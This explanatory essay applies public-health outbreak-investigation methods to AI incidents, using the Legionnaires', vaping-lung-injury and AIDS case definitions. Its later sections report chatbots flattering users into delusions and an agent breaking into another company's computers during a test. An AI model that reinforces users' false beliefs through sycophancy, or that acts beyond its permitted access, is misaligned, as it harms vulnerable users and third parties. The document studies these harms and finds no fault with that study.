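# Investigating AI incidents with the procedures of public health outbreak investigation

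## How an outbreak is investigated, and what counts as an AI incident

An outbreak is a rise in cases of a disease above what health officials expect in a given place, period and group of people. When the cause is unknown, public health agencies follow a standard procedure to find it and prevent further illness. In the United States, local and state health departments start the investigation and can call in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, when a problem exceeds their capacity.

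CDC's *Lesson 6*, the chapter on outbreaks in the agency's epidemiology course, divides an outbreak investigation into thirteen steps. Investigators prepare for the field, establish that there is an outbreak, verify the diagnosis, construct a working case definition, find cases and record them, describe them by time, place and person, form hypotheses, test them, revise them if necessary, compare the results with laboratory and environmental findings, control the outbreak, keep watching for new cases, and communicate what they found. The order is flexible, and several steps often run at once. Officials usually confirm an outbreak before anyone prepares to travel. Control is the eleventh step, but CDC tells investigators to begin it as early as they can, sometimes before the investigation itself. For example, if a child with measles comes to a school full of unvaccinated children, the health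 department can start vaccinating before it investigates where the child caught the disease.

The 1976 outbreak that gave Legionnaires' disease its name shows how the procedure works in a difficult case. The Pennsylvania branch of the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, held its convention in Philadelphia from July 21 to 24, with the Bellevue-Stratford Hotel as its headquarters. About 4,400 people attended. Some fell ill before the convention ended, and many more did in the week after it.

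### Noticing the outbreak

At 8:30 on the morning of Monday, August 2, a nurse at a veterans' hospital in Philadelphia telephoned CDC about two patients with severe respiratory illness, one of whom had died. Both had been at the convention. *Defining Field Epidemiology*, by Goodman, Buehler and Mott, recounts that calls to city and state officials then turned up 18 deaths among attendees, all since July 26. By that evening officials knew of 71 more cases. The speed of events left little time for preparation, which in CDC's scheme covers background reading, laboratory supplies and an agreement on who is in charge. That agreement came quickly. Because the problem was statewide, the Pennsylvania Department of Health became the centre for planning and data.

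Health agencies normally hope to notice outbreaks through surveillance, the continuous collection and analysis of reports. Philadelphia kept a running count of deaths from pneumonia and influenza, but Fraser, Tsai and colleagues (1977), in *Legionnaires’ Disease*, the main paper on the investigation, found no rise in it even when they went back to look. The count covered only city residents, and the sick lived all over Pennsylvania. The outbreak was discovered because a nurse saw that two patients had the same recent history.

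To establish whether there is an outbreak, investigators compare the number of cases with the number they would expect. Fraser and colleagues estimated from the ages of the conventioneers that about 1.2 of them would die in an ordinary week. Between July 27 and August 16 there were 26 more deaths than expected, so there was no doubt that this was an outbreak. Many other alarms are harder to judge. Four cancers in one neighbourhood may be within the normal range, and CDC warns that reports of a disease can climb because of publicity, a better laboratory test or growth in the local population, even when the rate of illness hasn't changed.

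The 1976 investigators got stuck on verifying the diagnosis. They knew the patients had pneumonia but not what had caused it. Former CDC director David Sencer and the microbiologist Joseph McDade gave two reasons in a 1997 note to *Respiratory Infection* (1976), a reprint of CDC's first reports. The chest X-rays showed a pattern that doctors then took as a sign of a virus, and the usual laboratory stains did not colour the bacterium responsible, so nobody could see it in the lungs of patients who had died.

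Many people expected swine flu, which had killed a soldier in New Jersey earlier that year, but tests ruled it out within days. The September 3, 1976, issue of CDC's *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report* lists many other tests, none of which pointed to a common cause. Laboratories had looked for plague, typhoid, Lassa virus, psittacosis (parrot fever) and dozens of other infections, measured 17 metals in tissue from three patients, and run about 300 analyses for organic poisons. The tests for nickel were inconclusive, partly because of the way the specimens had been collected. Investigators therefore could not use the evidence they had kept to rule out nickel carbonyl, a toxic industrial chemical that was one of the leading explanations.

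### Defining and counting the cases

Investigators can count cases of an illness they cannot explain if they first agree on what a case is. A case definition is the set of written criteria they use to decide whether to count a person. It usually combines symptoms with limits on time, place and person, and it often has tiers for stronger and weaker evidence. In Philadelphia, a patient had to have attended the convention or entered the headquarters hotel, and to have fallen ill between July 1 and August 18. The patient also needed either a cough and a fever of at least 38.9°C, or any fever and signs of pneumonia on a chest X-ray.

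Epidemiologists added the hotel to the case definition on August 14, after people with no link to the American Legion fell ill after visiting it, according to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Legionnaires’ Disease*. This brought in cases that the investigation would otherwise have missed. But CDC warns in its course against including a suspected exposure, meaning contact with a possible cause, in the case definition. If only people who entered the hotel can be cases, finding that all the cases had been there is not evidence that the hotel was the source.

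As a partial remedy, the investigators kept a separate list of people who had the same symptoms and had been within one block of the hotel but had not gone in. They called this illness Broad Street pneumonia, after the street outside, and found 39 patients, who later proved to be some of the most useful in the investigation.

They also explain why published totals for the outbreak differ. Fraser and colleagues counted 182 cases and 29 deaths under the main definition. Including Broad Street pneumonia adds 39 cases and 5 deaths, for totals of 221 and 34. *Genomic Analysis Reveals Novel Diversity among the 1976 Philadelphia Legionnaires’ Disease Outbreak* (2016), by Mercante, Morrison and colleagues, CDC scientists who searched the agency's archives, uses the larger totals. These are probably better, since blood tests showed signs of the same infection in 9 of the 14 Broad Street patients with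 adequate samples. The other five may have had ordinary pneumonia, so the true number of cases could be a little under 221.

Most of these people did not come forward on their own. The patients who first alert a health department are often a small and unrepresentative part of the total, so investigators search for the rest, a step epidemiologists call case finding. In Pennsylvania, public health nurses made daily rounds of the hospitals in their districts. Philadelphia opened a telephone hotline, and staff scanned news reports for cases they hadn't been told about. Others checked emergency-room and admission records at three city-centre hospitals for signs that the illness was also affecting people with no connection to the convention, and found none.

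Investigators record what they learn in a line list, a table with one row for each case and columns for age, sex, date of onset, test results, outcome and possible exposures. Anyone can scan down a column to see what the cases have in common. CDC notes that many epidemiologists still keep their line lists by hand.

To turn a line list's count of cases into a rate, investigators need a denominator, the number of people who could have become cases. On August 9 officials sent questionnaires to the commanders of all 1,002 American Legion posts in Pennsylvania and asked them to find everyone who had gone to Philadelphia. People who had attended returned 3,683 forms. Dividing the 149 cases among conventioneers by 3,683 gives an attack rate (the share of a group that falls ill) of 4.0%.

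The same survey shows how an incomplete denominator can distort an attack rate. The rate among the veterans' relatives appeared to be 6.3%, almost as high as the 6.8% among official delegates. But only 2 of the 17 sick relatives had returned a form, compared with 72 of the 125 sick delegates. If healthy relatives were as unlikely to return one as sick relatives, the survey had missed most of them, and Fraser and colleagues estimated that the true rate could be about 1.6%.

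### Describing the cases by time, place and person

Before testing any theory, investigators describe the outbreak and see what the pattern suggests. To show its timing, they draw an epidemic curve, a bar chart of cases by date of onset. In Philadelphia, the curve rose steeply from July 22 to 25, stayed level until July 28 and then fell, with scattered cases until August 16. Such a steep rise suggests that many people were exposed to the same source at about the same time. An illness that passes from person to person would, in theory, produce a series of waves, each larger than the last.

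The pattern by place was odder, because delegates who slept at the headquarters hotel were more likely to fall ill than those who slept elsewhere, yet the bedrooms of those who fell ill did not cluster on any floor or corridor. The description by person showed that 142 of the 182 patients were male and that the risk for delegates rose with age, from 3.7% among those under 40 to 12.3% among those 70 and over. Together, these patterns narrowed the search to something in or near the hotel that reached many people over several days, but they did not identify the cause.

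### Testing an explanation

Epidemiologists have two standard ways to test whether an exposure is associated with an illness. In a cohort study, they take a whole group, such as everyone at a banquet, and compare the risk of illness between members who had the exposure and members who did not. In a case-control study, they start with people who are already ill, choose a comparison group who are not (the controls), and ask both groups about their exposures.

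The invented figures below are for 200 hotel guests, half of whom spent time in the lobby.

| | Ill | Well | Total | Risk of illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spent time in the lobby | 30 | 70 | 100 | 30% |
| Did not | 10 | 90 | 100 | 10% |

A cohort study of all 200 guests gives a relative risk of 30% ÷ 10% = 3.0. Guests who used the lobby were three times as likely to fall ill as those who did not. A relative risk of 1.0 would mean the lobby made no difference.

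Now suppose the hotel has lost its guest register. The investigators can trace the 40 sick guests through hospitals, but they can reach only 80 of the 160 who stayed well. If those 80 are typical, 35 of them used the lobby and 45 did not. Dividing the 30 sick lobby users by the 65 lobby users interviewed gives 46%, but this is not a valid estimate of risk because it depends on how many healthy guests the investigators happened to reach. They can still compare odds. The odds of having used the lobby are 30 to 10 among the sick and 35 to 45 among the well, so the odds ratio is (30 × 45) ÷ (35 × 10), or about 3.9. The full table gives the same ratio, (30 × 90) ÷ (70 × 10).

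This is why investigators use case-control studies when they have no denominator. The odds ratio here exceeds the relative risk of 3.0 because illness was common in the invented hotel. When illness is rare, the two are nearly equal. With 3 cases per 1,000 lobby users and 1 per 1,000 other guests, both would be about 3.0.

CDC gives an example from a later outbreak of Legionnaires' disease in Louisiana. Investigators compared 27 patients with 54 controls. The two groups had had about equal contact with the town's cooling towers, an obvious possible source. But 25 of the 27 patients had shopped at one grocery store, compared with 28 of the 54 controls, an odds ratio of 11.6. The estimate was rough because the study was small (the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.3 to 78.7), but chance alone was very unlikely to explain the difference. Investigators then asked where people had gone inside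 the store, which led them to a machine that sprayed mist over the vegetables. A laboratory found the outbreak strain in the machine's water tank.

An association can also mislead. In Philadelphia, 45 of the 69 sick delegates who answered had drunk water at the hotel, compared with 469 of 976 healthy ones. The difference was statistically significant, with an odds ratio of about 2.0, and taken alone it would have pointed to the water. But 35% of the sick delegates said they never drank any, and neither had any of the people with Broad Street pneumonia, who had not been inside the hotel. Fraser and colleagues therefore doubted that water was the route of infection.

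The investigators also found evidence against spread from person to person. In one survey that covered 193 household contacts of patients, none had caught the illness. No restaurant, shared meal or street vendor stood out as a source. The illness was instead linked to time spent in two places. Among people staying at the hotel, patients had spent an average of 259 minutes in the lobby, compared with 142 for healthy conventioneers. Patients with a positive blood test were also about twice as likely as controls to have watched the convention's parade from the pavement directly in front of the hotel.

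The staff who worked in the lobby had not fallen ill, which seemed to count against it as the place of exposure. But blood samples showed that many hotel employees had antibodies to the bacterium that CDC eventually found. Those who had started work before 1975 were more likely to have them (59%, against 24% of newer staff), so they may have become immune after years of low exposure. Fraser and colleagues concluded by elimination that the illness had probably spread through the air.

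### Five months to find the bacterium

The surveys pointed to a place and a likely route, but they could not identify the organism, and the laboratory nearly missed it. Munson (2026), in *Biographical Feature*, bases its account on interviews with McDade, who worked on rickettsiae, bacteria that grow only inside living cells. McDade had to rule out Q fever, a remote possibility. This involved injecting guinea pigs with tissue from patients, then transferring material from the sick animals into hens' eggs. The standard procedure was to add penicillin and streptomycin to the eggs to suppress stray bacteria. A few bacteria still appeared, and McDade dismissed them as contamination because CDC's bacteriology laboratories had already excluded a bacterial cause.

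At the end of December McDade looked at the old slides again and found cells packed with bacteria. Repeating the experiment without the antibiotics produced abundant growth. A colleague then supplied blood samples without saying which were which, and every sample from the Pennsylvania outbreak reacted with the new organism. Mercante and colleagues, who searched the archive, date the first isolates to January 11, 1977. CDC announced the discovery on January 18, five and a half months after the nurse's call. The bacterium was later named *Legionella pneumophila*.

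Stored samples supported the discovery but also showed, embarrassingly, that the disease had been missed before. CDC still had blood from an unsolved outbreak of pneumonia at a psychiatric hospital in Washington in the mid-1960s, and 13 of the 14 patients tested had clear signs of the same infection. The disease had struck a 1974 convention of the Odd Fellows, a fraternal society, and killed two people, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The Legionnaires’ outbreak in Philly 50 years ago* (2026). That convention had met at the Bellevue-Stratford too, but the hotel had no warning of the later outbreak because nobody had recognised the disease in 1974.

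Finding the source took even longer. In December 1977, Fraser and colleagues wrote that they did not know where the bacterium had come from. CDC later concluded that it had grown in a cooling tower on the roof, according to Distillations' *The Philly Killer at 50* (2026). Droplets from the tower had drifted down the side of the building, into the air intake and over people on the street.

### Acting and communicating without the answer

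Goodman and colleagues regard deciding when the evidence is good enough to act on as a defining part of field work. Acting too early and acting too late both do harm. At Crater Lake National Park in Oregon in 1975, investigators of an intestinal disease delayed control measures by one day to get firmer data. The delay led to a congressional hearing and accusations of a cover-up.

In Philadelphia, the state's health director, Leonard Bachman, considered quarantining the whole city while swine flu still seemed possible. The main reason to do so disappeared when investigators found early on that patients were not infecting their families. Investigators also had no known source to shut off. The outbreak faded in August, and nobody could explain why. Investigators kept checking for new cases. They reached 194 people by telephone who had registered at the headquarters hotel in the two weeks after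 the convention, and none reported a matching illness.

Bachman held press conferences every day, sometimes twice a day, but the public still drew its own conclusions. Occupancy at the Bellevue-Stratford fell from 80% to as low as 3% before the hotel closed in November. A congressman called a hearing on what he regarded as a failed investigation. When the bacterium was finally found, Charles Shepard, the head of McDade's laboratory, wanted to publish in a scientific journal before telling anyone. Sencer wanted to tell health departments at once because the information might prevent other cases. They agreed to publish in a special issue of CDC's weekly bulletin, which came out four days after Sencer heard about the discovery.

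### What counts as an AI incident

Applying this procedure to artificial intelligence requires a few more terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Many people know these models as chatbots, which reply to messages. An agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions. It may run a command on a computer, read the result, open a website and fill in a form, and continue for hours without anyone approving each step.

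Companies and outside testers evaluate models before and after release by giving them set tasks. Each attempt at a task is called an evaluation run. Runs usually take place in a closed computing environment to contain mistakes. Testers may repeat the same task hundreds of times because a model's behavior can vary between attempts. The transcript of a run records the instructions the model received, its written reasoning, its actions and their results.

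An AI incident usually means an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. Some definitions also include near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, and the organisations that collect incidents differ on what they include. An incident may be a man coming to believe, after weeks of conversation with a chatbot, that he has a secret mission, or an agent breaking into another company's computers during a test. The natural unit to count is a person in the first case, as in medicine, but may be an evaluation run in the second.

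The terms used in outbreak investigation apply fairly easily to AI incidents. Exposure means using a given system or coming into contact with it, and the denominator is the number of users, conversations or runs in which the problem could have appeared. A line list can have one row per run. In some respects the evidence is better than what investigators had in 1976, when they relied on convention delegates to remember how long they had stood in a lobby three weeks earlier. Researchers studying an AI incident can read transcripts, and they can put a model back into the same situation many times, which no doctor could do with a patient.

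Evidence about an AI incident can be harder to obtain than it was in Philadelphia, where public officials could ask hospitals, a hotel and a thousand local veterans' posts for what they had. The company that built a commercial AI model usually holds its transcripts and the figures on how many people use it. Which of CDC's steps are possible in an AI incident, and who can carry them out?

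## Defining a case before the cause is known: the 2019 vaping lung injuries

In the summer of 2019, doctors in the United States began to see severe lung injuries in young people who vaped. The illness was later named EVALI, for e-cigarette, or vaping, product use–associated lung injury. Nobody knew the cause, and no test could confirm the illness. Health agencies still had to decide which patients to count, and their choice affected the apparent size of the outbreak and their chances of finding the cause.

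On July 10, 2019, Wisconsin's health department learned of five previously healthy adolescents who had vaped before falling ill (Pray, Atti and colleagues, 2020, *E-cigarette, or Vaping, Product Use–Associated Lung Injury Among Clusters of Patients*). Wisconsin and Illinois opened a joint investigation that month, and 25 states had reported 215 possible cases to CDC by August 27. Officials suspected a chemical because all the patients had vaped, laboratories had found no consistent sign of an infection, and many patients had taken antibiotics without getting better (Schier, Meiman and colleagues, 2019, *Severe Pulmonary Disease Associated with Electronic-Cigarette–Product Use*). But the patients had used many different products, and investigators could not find one common to all of them.

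### What each criterion was for

CDC issued an interim case definition on August 30 and a slightly reworded version on September 18. The later version, *2019 Lung Injury Surveillance Primary Case Definitions* (2019), has two tiers, which differ only in their infection criteria.

| Criterion | Confirmed case | Probable case |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Vaping or dabbing (inhaling heated cannabis concentrate) in the 90 days before symptoms began | Same |
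| Lung damage | Abnormal patches on a chest X-ray or CT scan | Same |
| Infection | Negative tests for a panel of respiratory viruses, for influenza if it was circulating locally, and for any other infection the doctors had reason to check | Doctors found an infection, or had not done the minimum tests, but believed that infection was not the only cause |
| Other diagnoses | No evidence in the medical record of another plausible cause, such as heart disease, rheumatic disease or cancer | Same |

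The exposure criterion tied patients to the outbreak. Many conditions damage the lungs, so without it officials would have had to sort through pneumonia patients across the country. The criterion went against CDC's own advice to leave the suspected exposure out of a definition, but CDC limited the harm by counting any device and any substance, including nicotine, cannabis products and flavourings. Investigators could therefore use the cases to compare substances, but not to show that vaping itself was dangerous.

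The scan criterion required physical evidence of injury because patients often had a cough, fever or nausea, which millions of people with ordinary illnesses also have.

The infection criterion excluded patients with pneumonia from a known germ. The tests it mentions include one for *Legionella*, the bacterium that CDC had struggled to identify in 1976. The last criterion excluded patients whose lung injury had another explanation. Together, these two criteria made EVALI a diagnosis of exclusion, so its reliability depended on how thoroughly hospitals looked for other causes. A hospital that ran few tests was likely to miss them.

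The probable tier included patients whose evidence was mixed or incomplete. Some had tested positive for an infection and others had not been tested, and for both groups health officials relied on the judgment of the treating doctors. CDC noted that the definitions were for surveillance, not diagnosis, so a doctor could treat a patient for EVALI whether or not health officials counted that patient as a case.

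### How many people fell ill

By February 18, 2020, states had reported 2,807 hospitalised patients or deaths, and 68 people had died, according to CDC's *Outbreak of Lung Injury Associated with the Use of E-Cigarette, or Vaping* (2020). Krishnasamy, Hallowell and colleagues (2020), in *Characteristics of a Nationwide Outbreak of E-cigarette, or Vaping, Product Use–Associated*, reported that 53% of the 2,668 patients reported by mid-January were confirmed cases and 47% were probable cases. The median age of these patients was 24, and two-thirds were male. Weekly hospital admissions peaked at 215 in mid-September 2019.

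The total differs from the number of people whom vaping made ill. On December 3, 2019, CDC stopped counting patients who had not been hospitalised, unless they died, and removed them from its earlier totals, so the count missed milder illness. Washington State's *2019 Lung Injury Surveillance Case Definition (CDC)* (2019) uses the national criteria but includes a note that the state was investigating only hospitalised patients. Later laboratory work suggested that the count also included some people who had a different illness.

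Emergency department records were a second source of evidence that the outbreak was real. Vaping-related visits rose sharply from the second week of August and peaked in September at 116 per million visits. Krishnasamy and colleagues caution that publicity may have affected these figures, because patients and staff who had heard about the outbreak were more likely to mention vaping.

### From vaping to vitamin E acetate

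Investigators began by interviewing patients. *E-cigarette Product Use, or Vaping, Among Persons with Associated Lung Injury* (Ghinai, Pray and colleagues, 2019) describes 86 of the 127 patients then known in Illinois and Wisconsin. These 86 named 234 products under 87 brand names. Seventy-five of them (87%) had vaped THC, the main psychoactive compound in cannabis, and 61 (71%) had vaped nicotine. Nearly all the THC came in prefilled cartridges, mostly from friends, dealers and other informal sources. Two-thirds of the patients had used cartridges labelled Dank Vapes, but the shared label did not necessarily mean a shared source, since anyone could buy the packaging online and there was no obvious central producer.

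Patients also had reasons to hide what they had used, because recreational cannabis was illegal in both Wisconsin and Illinois. Eight Wisconsin patients at first denied using THC. Investigators checked medical charts, interviewed the patients again and talked to their sick friends, and found that five of the eight had used it. In Illinois, two patients under 18 filled in the first questionnaire with their parents present and disclosed probable THC use only in a private interview.

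Since all the patients had vaped, it was useful to compare them with people who vaped and stayed well. Illinois put a survey online to find such people, and 4,631 eligible people answered. Navon, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Risk Factors for E-Cigarette, or Vaping, Product Use–Associated Lung Injury (EVALI)*, found that 21% of respondents had vaped THC in the previous three months, compared with 85% of 66 patients aged 18 to 44. The respondents were older than the patients, which accounts for some of the gap, but even among respondents aged 18 to 24, only 36% had vaped THC.

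Navon and colleagues then compared the patients with 519 respondents of similar age who had all vaped THC. Among THC users, patients had about nine times the odds of having obtained it informally (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 39.4) and 8.5 times the odds of having used Dank Vapes (3.8 to 19.0). The exact figures are unreliable because the intervals are wide and the respondents had chosen to take part. Still, the pattern shifted suspicion from THC itself to something in the illicit cartridges.

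Laboratories were meanwhile testing the products. In September, New York's state laboratory reported on 34 patients, each of whom had used at least one THC product containing vitamin E acetate, an oily form of vitamin E found in supplements and skin creams. Some illicit sellers used it to dilute THC oil. Nationally, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates tobacco products and medicines, found vitamin E acetate in only half of 511 THC samples linked to patients, according to its *Lung Injuries Associated with Use of Vaping Products*. Many patients had handed in several products, though, and the share was higher when counted by patient. Of the 93 identified patients whose samples the FDA had analysed, 73% had products containing THC, and 81% of that group had at least one product containing vitamin E acetate.

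To find out whether vitamin E acetate was a new additive, Minnesota's health department tested 10 products that police had seized in 2018, before the outbreak, and found none of it in them. All 20 cartridges that it tested from a September 2019 seizure contained it. The comparison is weaker than it looks because of what the 2018 samples were. Taylor, Wiens and colleagues (2019), in *Characteristics of E-cigarette, or Vaping, Products Used by Patients*, report that five were bulk liquids that appeared to be flavourings, and only two of those contained any THC. The other five were cartridges with the same label from a single raid. The tests did weaken the case against another oil, medium-chain triglycerides, which was in the cartridges from both years.

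The best evidence came from lung fluid, which doctors sometimes collect by rinsing part of the lung to help them decide on treatment. CDC asked states for these samples, and Blount and Karwowski (2019) found vitamin E acetate in 48 of 51 patients from 16 states and in none of 99 healthy people. They also tested for several other suspected substances, including plant oils and petroleum distillates, but found only coconut oil in one patient and limonene, a compound used in flavoured nicotine liquids, in another. The samples also contradicted some interview answers, since 9 of 11 patients who said they had not vaped THC had traces of it in their lungs.

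All 25 confirmed patients tested positive for vitamin E acetate, as did 23 of the 26 probable ones. The three who tested negative had other possible diagnoses. One had taken an overdose of sedatives and oxycodone, another turned out to have a fungal infection, and the third had bacterial pneumonia. These results are consistent with some of the probable patients having a different illness, but three patients are too few to be sure.

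The 0 out of 99 result in the comparison group is weaker evidence than it appears. The participants came from an earlier study of smoking, and none reported vaping THC. Researchers had collected 90 of the 99 samples before 2019, when the additive was rarer. The result shows that vitamin E acetate is not normally present in the lungs of smokers, nicotine vapers or people who do neither. To tell whether it, rather than something else in the illicit cartridges, caused the injuries, investigators would have needed lung fluid from healthy people who had vaped the same cartridges in the same months.

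Blount and Karwowski accepted that vitamin E acetate might be only a marker for another poison. That poison would have to occur alongside it in lung fluid, be in use nationwide, and have entered THC products, or become much more concentrated in them, in 2019. They had found no such poison. They also had a plausible mechanism by which vitamin E acetate could cause harm. It may disrupt surfactant, the film that helps the lungs work, and when heated it might release ketene, an irritant gas.

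In its final case count update, on February 25, 2020, CDC (2020) called vitamin E acetate "a primary cause" of EVALI but could not rule out other chemicals in some cases. About 14% of patients with information on what they had used reported vaping only nicotine. Krishnasamy and colleagues suggest that some of these patients may not have known or admitted what was in their products, some may not have had EVALI, and some may really have vaped only nicotine. No one could say exactly why the outbreak declined, but warnings, police action and sellers dropping the additive may all have helped.

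In early September, before the laboratory results were in, CDC was already advising people to consider not vaping at all and to avoid buying products off the street. The warning about street products was well targeted, even though the lung-fluid study didn't come out until more than three months later.

### The trade between a loose and a strict definition

Blount and Karwowski describe the EVALI definition as "intentionally sensitive". The sensitivity of a definition is the share of true cases that it includes. Its specificity is the share of people without the disease that it excludes. Loosening a definition usually raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. Loose and strict definitions both put some people in the wrong group, which epidemiologists call misclassification.

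To compare two case definitions, suppose a hospital system has 1,000 patients with lung problems, 100 of whom have a new disease.

| | True cases included | Others included | Total counted | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 95 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 185 | 95% | 90% |
| Strict | 60 of 100 | 5 of 900 | 65 | 60% | 99.4% |

The loose definition misses only five sick people, but almost half of those it includes (90 of 185) do not have the disease. Under the strict definition, 92% of the people counted are true cases, but it misses 40 sick people.

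Suppose that 90% of true cases had used a certain product, compared with 30% of everyone else. Investigators compare the counted cases with unaffected controls, whose odds of exposure are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. On average, the number of exposed cases under each definition is 90% of the true cases it counts plus 30% of the others. The loose definition gives (0.9 × 95) + (0.3 × 90) = 112.5, and the strict one gives (0.9 × 60) + (0.3 × 5) = 55.5.

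| Cases used | Exposed | Not exposed | Odds of exposure | Odds ratio against controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cases only | 90 | 10 | 9.0 | 9.0 ÷ 0.43 = 21 |
| Strict definition | 55.5 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 5.8 ÷ 0.43 = about 14 |
| Loose definition | 112.5 | 72.5 | 1.55 | 1.55 ÷ 0.43 = 3.6 |

The product is equally dangerous in all three rows. The odds ratio falls because the people wrongly counted as cases are as likely as the controls to have used the product, which makes the two groups look more alike. Investigators would still notice an odds ratio of 3.6. But if only 50% of true cases had used the product, the true odds ratio would be 2.3, and the loose definition would reduce it to about 1.6, which investigators could easily attribute to chance or a flaw in their survey.

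The strict definition is still a poor choice for a health department that wants to warn people and find out how far a disease has spread, because it misses 40 of 100 cases. Counting fewer cases also makes an odds ratio less precise. The calculation also depends on the strict definition missing exposed and unexposed patients equally often. If doctors tested more thoroughly when a patient admitted to using the product, exposed patients would be more likely to qualify as confirmed, and the association could look stronger than it was.

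Real data from Illinois patients show something similar. Ghinai, Navon and colleagues (2020), in *Characteristics of Persons Who Report Using Only Nicotine-Containing Products Among Interviewed Patients*, classified 121 people by tier and by what they had vaped. Two of the 48 confirmed patients (4%) said they had used only nicotine products, compared with 15 of the 73 probable patients (21%). Nine of the nicotine-only patients had no sign of THC use, even in their medical records, and none of the nine was a confirmed case. The nine were older than the THC users, and seven were women, compared with a quarter of the THC users.

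These nine patients may still have had EVALI. Most fell short of the confirmed tier because doctors had not done enough tests for infection, sometimes because they had not considered it. Only three had been screened for cannabis. Some may have had another disease, some may have concealed THC use, and some may have been harmed by nicotine products. If investigators had excluded probable cases, they would have found a clearer association with THC but would have had no way of noticing this group.

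### How a new definition can double the count

Officials revised the definition of AIDS over many years. CDC published the first one in September 1982, before anyone had identified the virus or developed a test. According to CDC's *Update on Acquired Immune Deficiency Syndrome (AIDS)*, a case was a person with a disease that suggested a defect in the immune system and no known cause for that defect. Typical examples were Kaposi's sarcoma (a cancer) and a form of pneumonia rarely seen in healthy people. By then CDC had received reports of 593 cases and 243 deaths.

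Like the EVALI definition, this one worked by exclusion. CDC acknowledged that the definition missed people with milder illness and probably included some whose immune systems were normal. About 75% of the patients were gay or bisexual men, and most of the others belonged to a few other groups, such as people who injected drugs. CDC still asked doctors to report every patient who fitted the definition, including those outside these groups. If doctors had reported only the patients they expected, the reports would have made the disease appear confined to these groups even if it was not.

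By 1985 researchers had found the virus now called HIV, and laboratories could test for antibodies to it. CDC's *Revision of the Case Definition of Acquired Immunodeficiency Syndrome for National Reporting* added several diseases that counted only if the patient tested positive, such as Kaposi's sarcoma in people aged 60 or over. It also excluded patients who tested negative and had no other laboratory evidence of the disease. The change reclassified less than 1% of earlier cases. CDC kept cases under the old and new definitions distinguishable so that researchers could track the trend using a consistent definition.

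A further revision in 1987 made the list of qualifying diseases depend on the laboratory evidence available. MMWR's *1987 Revision of Case Definition for AIDS for Surveillance Purposes* (1987) records that state epidemiologists recommended applying the new definition to patients already on file. This can make figures more consistent over time, but the new totals for past years may not match those already published.

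The largest jump came in 1993. On January 1, CDC added three illnesses to the definition for people with HIV: tuberculosis of the lungs, recurrent pneumonia and invasive cervical cancer. It also added anyone with HIV whose count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys, had fallen below 200 per microlitre of blood. These people could now count as AIDS cases before they developed any of the listed diseases.

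Reported cases rose from 49,016 in 1992 to 103,500 in 1993, an increase of 111%. CDC's *Impact of the Expanded AIDS Surveillance Case Definition* separates the two definitions:

| | 1992 | 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported under the earlier criteria | 49,016 | 48,068 |
| Reported under the added criteria | – | 55,432 |
| Total | 49,016 | 103,500 |

Reports under the earlier criteria fell by 2%, but someone who saw only the totals would have concluded that the epidemic had doubled in a year. People reported under the added criteria were counted at an earlier stage of the illness, and 88% of them were alive at the time of the report, compared with 66% of the others. This difference might also have made the disease seem less deadly than before.

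Much of the rise came from a backlog. More than half of the cases reported in 1993 had been diagnosed in earlier years, and reports fell from 33,875 in the first quarter to 18,957 in the last. CDC expected this to happen only once. It also warned against reading too much into the 2% fall, because doctors who reported a patient on the basis of a low CD4 count may not have mentioned a disease that qualified under the old definition. Adopting a new definition can therefore change the count under the old one too.

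### Rules for a working definition

The EVALI and AIDS investigations support four rules that an investigator of AI incidents could also follow. The first is to write the case definition down before counting. Officials in 50 states had to classify patients whom CDC would never see, and their counts could be added together only because they all used the same written criteria. An AI company and an outside investigator reading the same transcripts would also need a shared written definition.

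The definition should also have tiers, so that investigators can search widely, keep one line list, and mark how strong the evidence is for each case. They can calculate an association for the confirmed cases alone and again for all cases. If the results differ, as they did for nicotine users in Illinois, the difference is worth investigating.

Investigators should keep the suspected cause out of the case definition while they are testing it. Otherwise every case is exposed by definition, as with the hotel in Philadelphia. If the definition has to include some exposure, it can name a broader one. The EVALI definition required vaping but not THC or vitamin E acetate, so investigators could still test both. Similarly, someone who suspects that one version of a chatbot is harming its users could count harmed people who had used any chatbot, and then compare the versions.

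Finally, every revision needs a date. The Government of Canada's *National Outbreak Case Definitions* (2019) for the vaping illness gives two dates at the top, one for the last revision and one for the last review, so that a reader can tell whether officials have looked at the criteria recently even if they left them unchanged. Investigators should also record which version of the definition each case met. An analyst can then separate the effect of a new definition on the case count from a real change in how often cases occur, as CDC did in 1993.

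## Delusions and self-harm after chatbot use: a health problem without an agreed case definition

The CDC had a case definition for the vaping illness about seven weeks after Wisconsin's health department heard of its first patients. Doctors still have no agreed definition for another new problem, the delusions (fixed false beliefs) that some people develop during long exchanges with chatbots. The press calls it AI psychosis. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, mainly through delusions or hallucinations. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, says the new term is not an established diagnosis and only describes psychotic symptoms that began or got worse while someone was using a chatbot.

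Another review, *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, describes a similar course in many of the reported cases. A person starts by using a chatbot for practical tasks and moves on to personal questions. The chatbot's replies support an unusual idea, the person becomes more convinced of it, and the next replies support it further. Researchers mostly blame sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with and flatter their users. Some people have also died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots.

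Of all AI incidents, these come closest to an ordinary outbreak, because the harm is in patients and doctors see some of them.

### How the problem came to light

The Danish psychiatrist Søren Østergaard suggested in 2023 that realistic conversations with a chatbot might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. News organisations later reported individual cases, clinicians published accounts of single patients, and families sued. The Human Line Project, a support group based in Montreal, began collecting accounts through an online form in August 2025.

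None of this came from a surveillance system. Psychiatrists writing in Psychiatric Times (2025) knew of no systematic monitoring of harm from chatbots, so they searched academic databases and other published reports for examples. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found only seven articles on AI psychosis. Six were conceptual, and the seventh tested chatbots on simulated users.

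Without a case definition, authors can count almost anything as a case. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* presents its evidence as a numbered list of cases, but Case 21 is an expert commentary and Case 22 is a review of earlier research. Neither could be entered in an outbreak investigation's line list, where each row describes one person.

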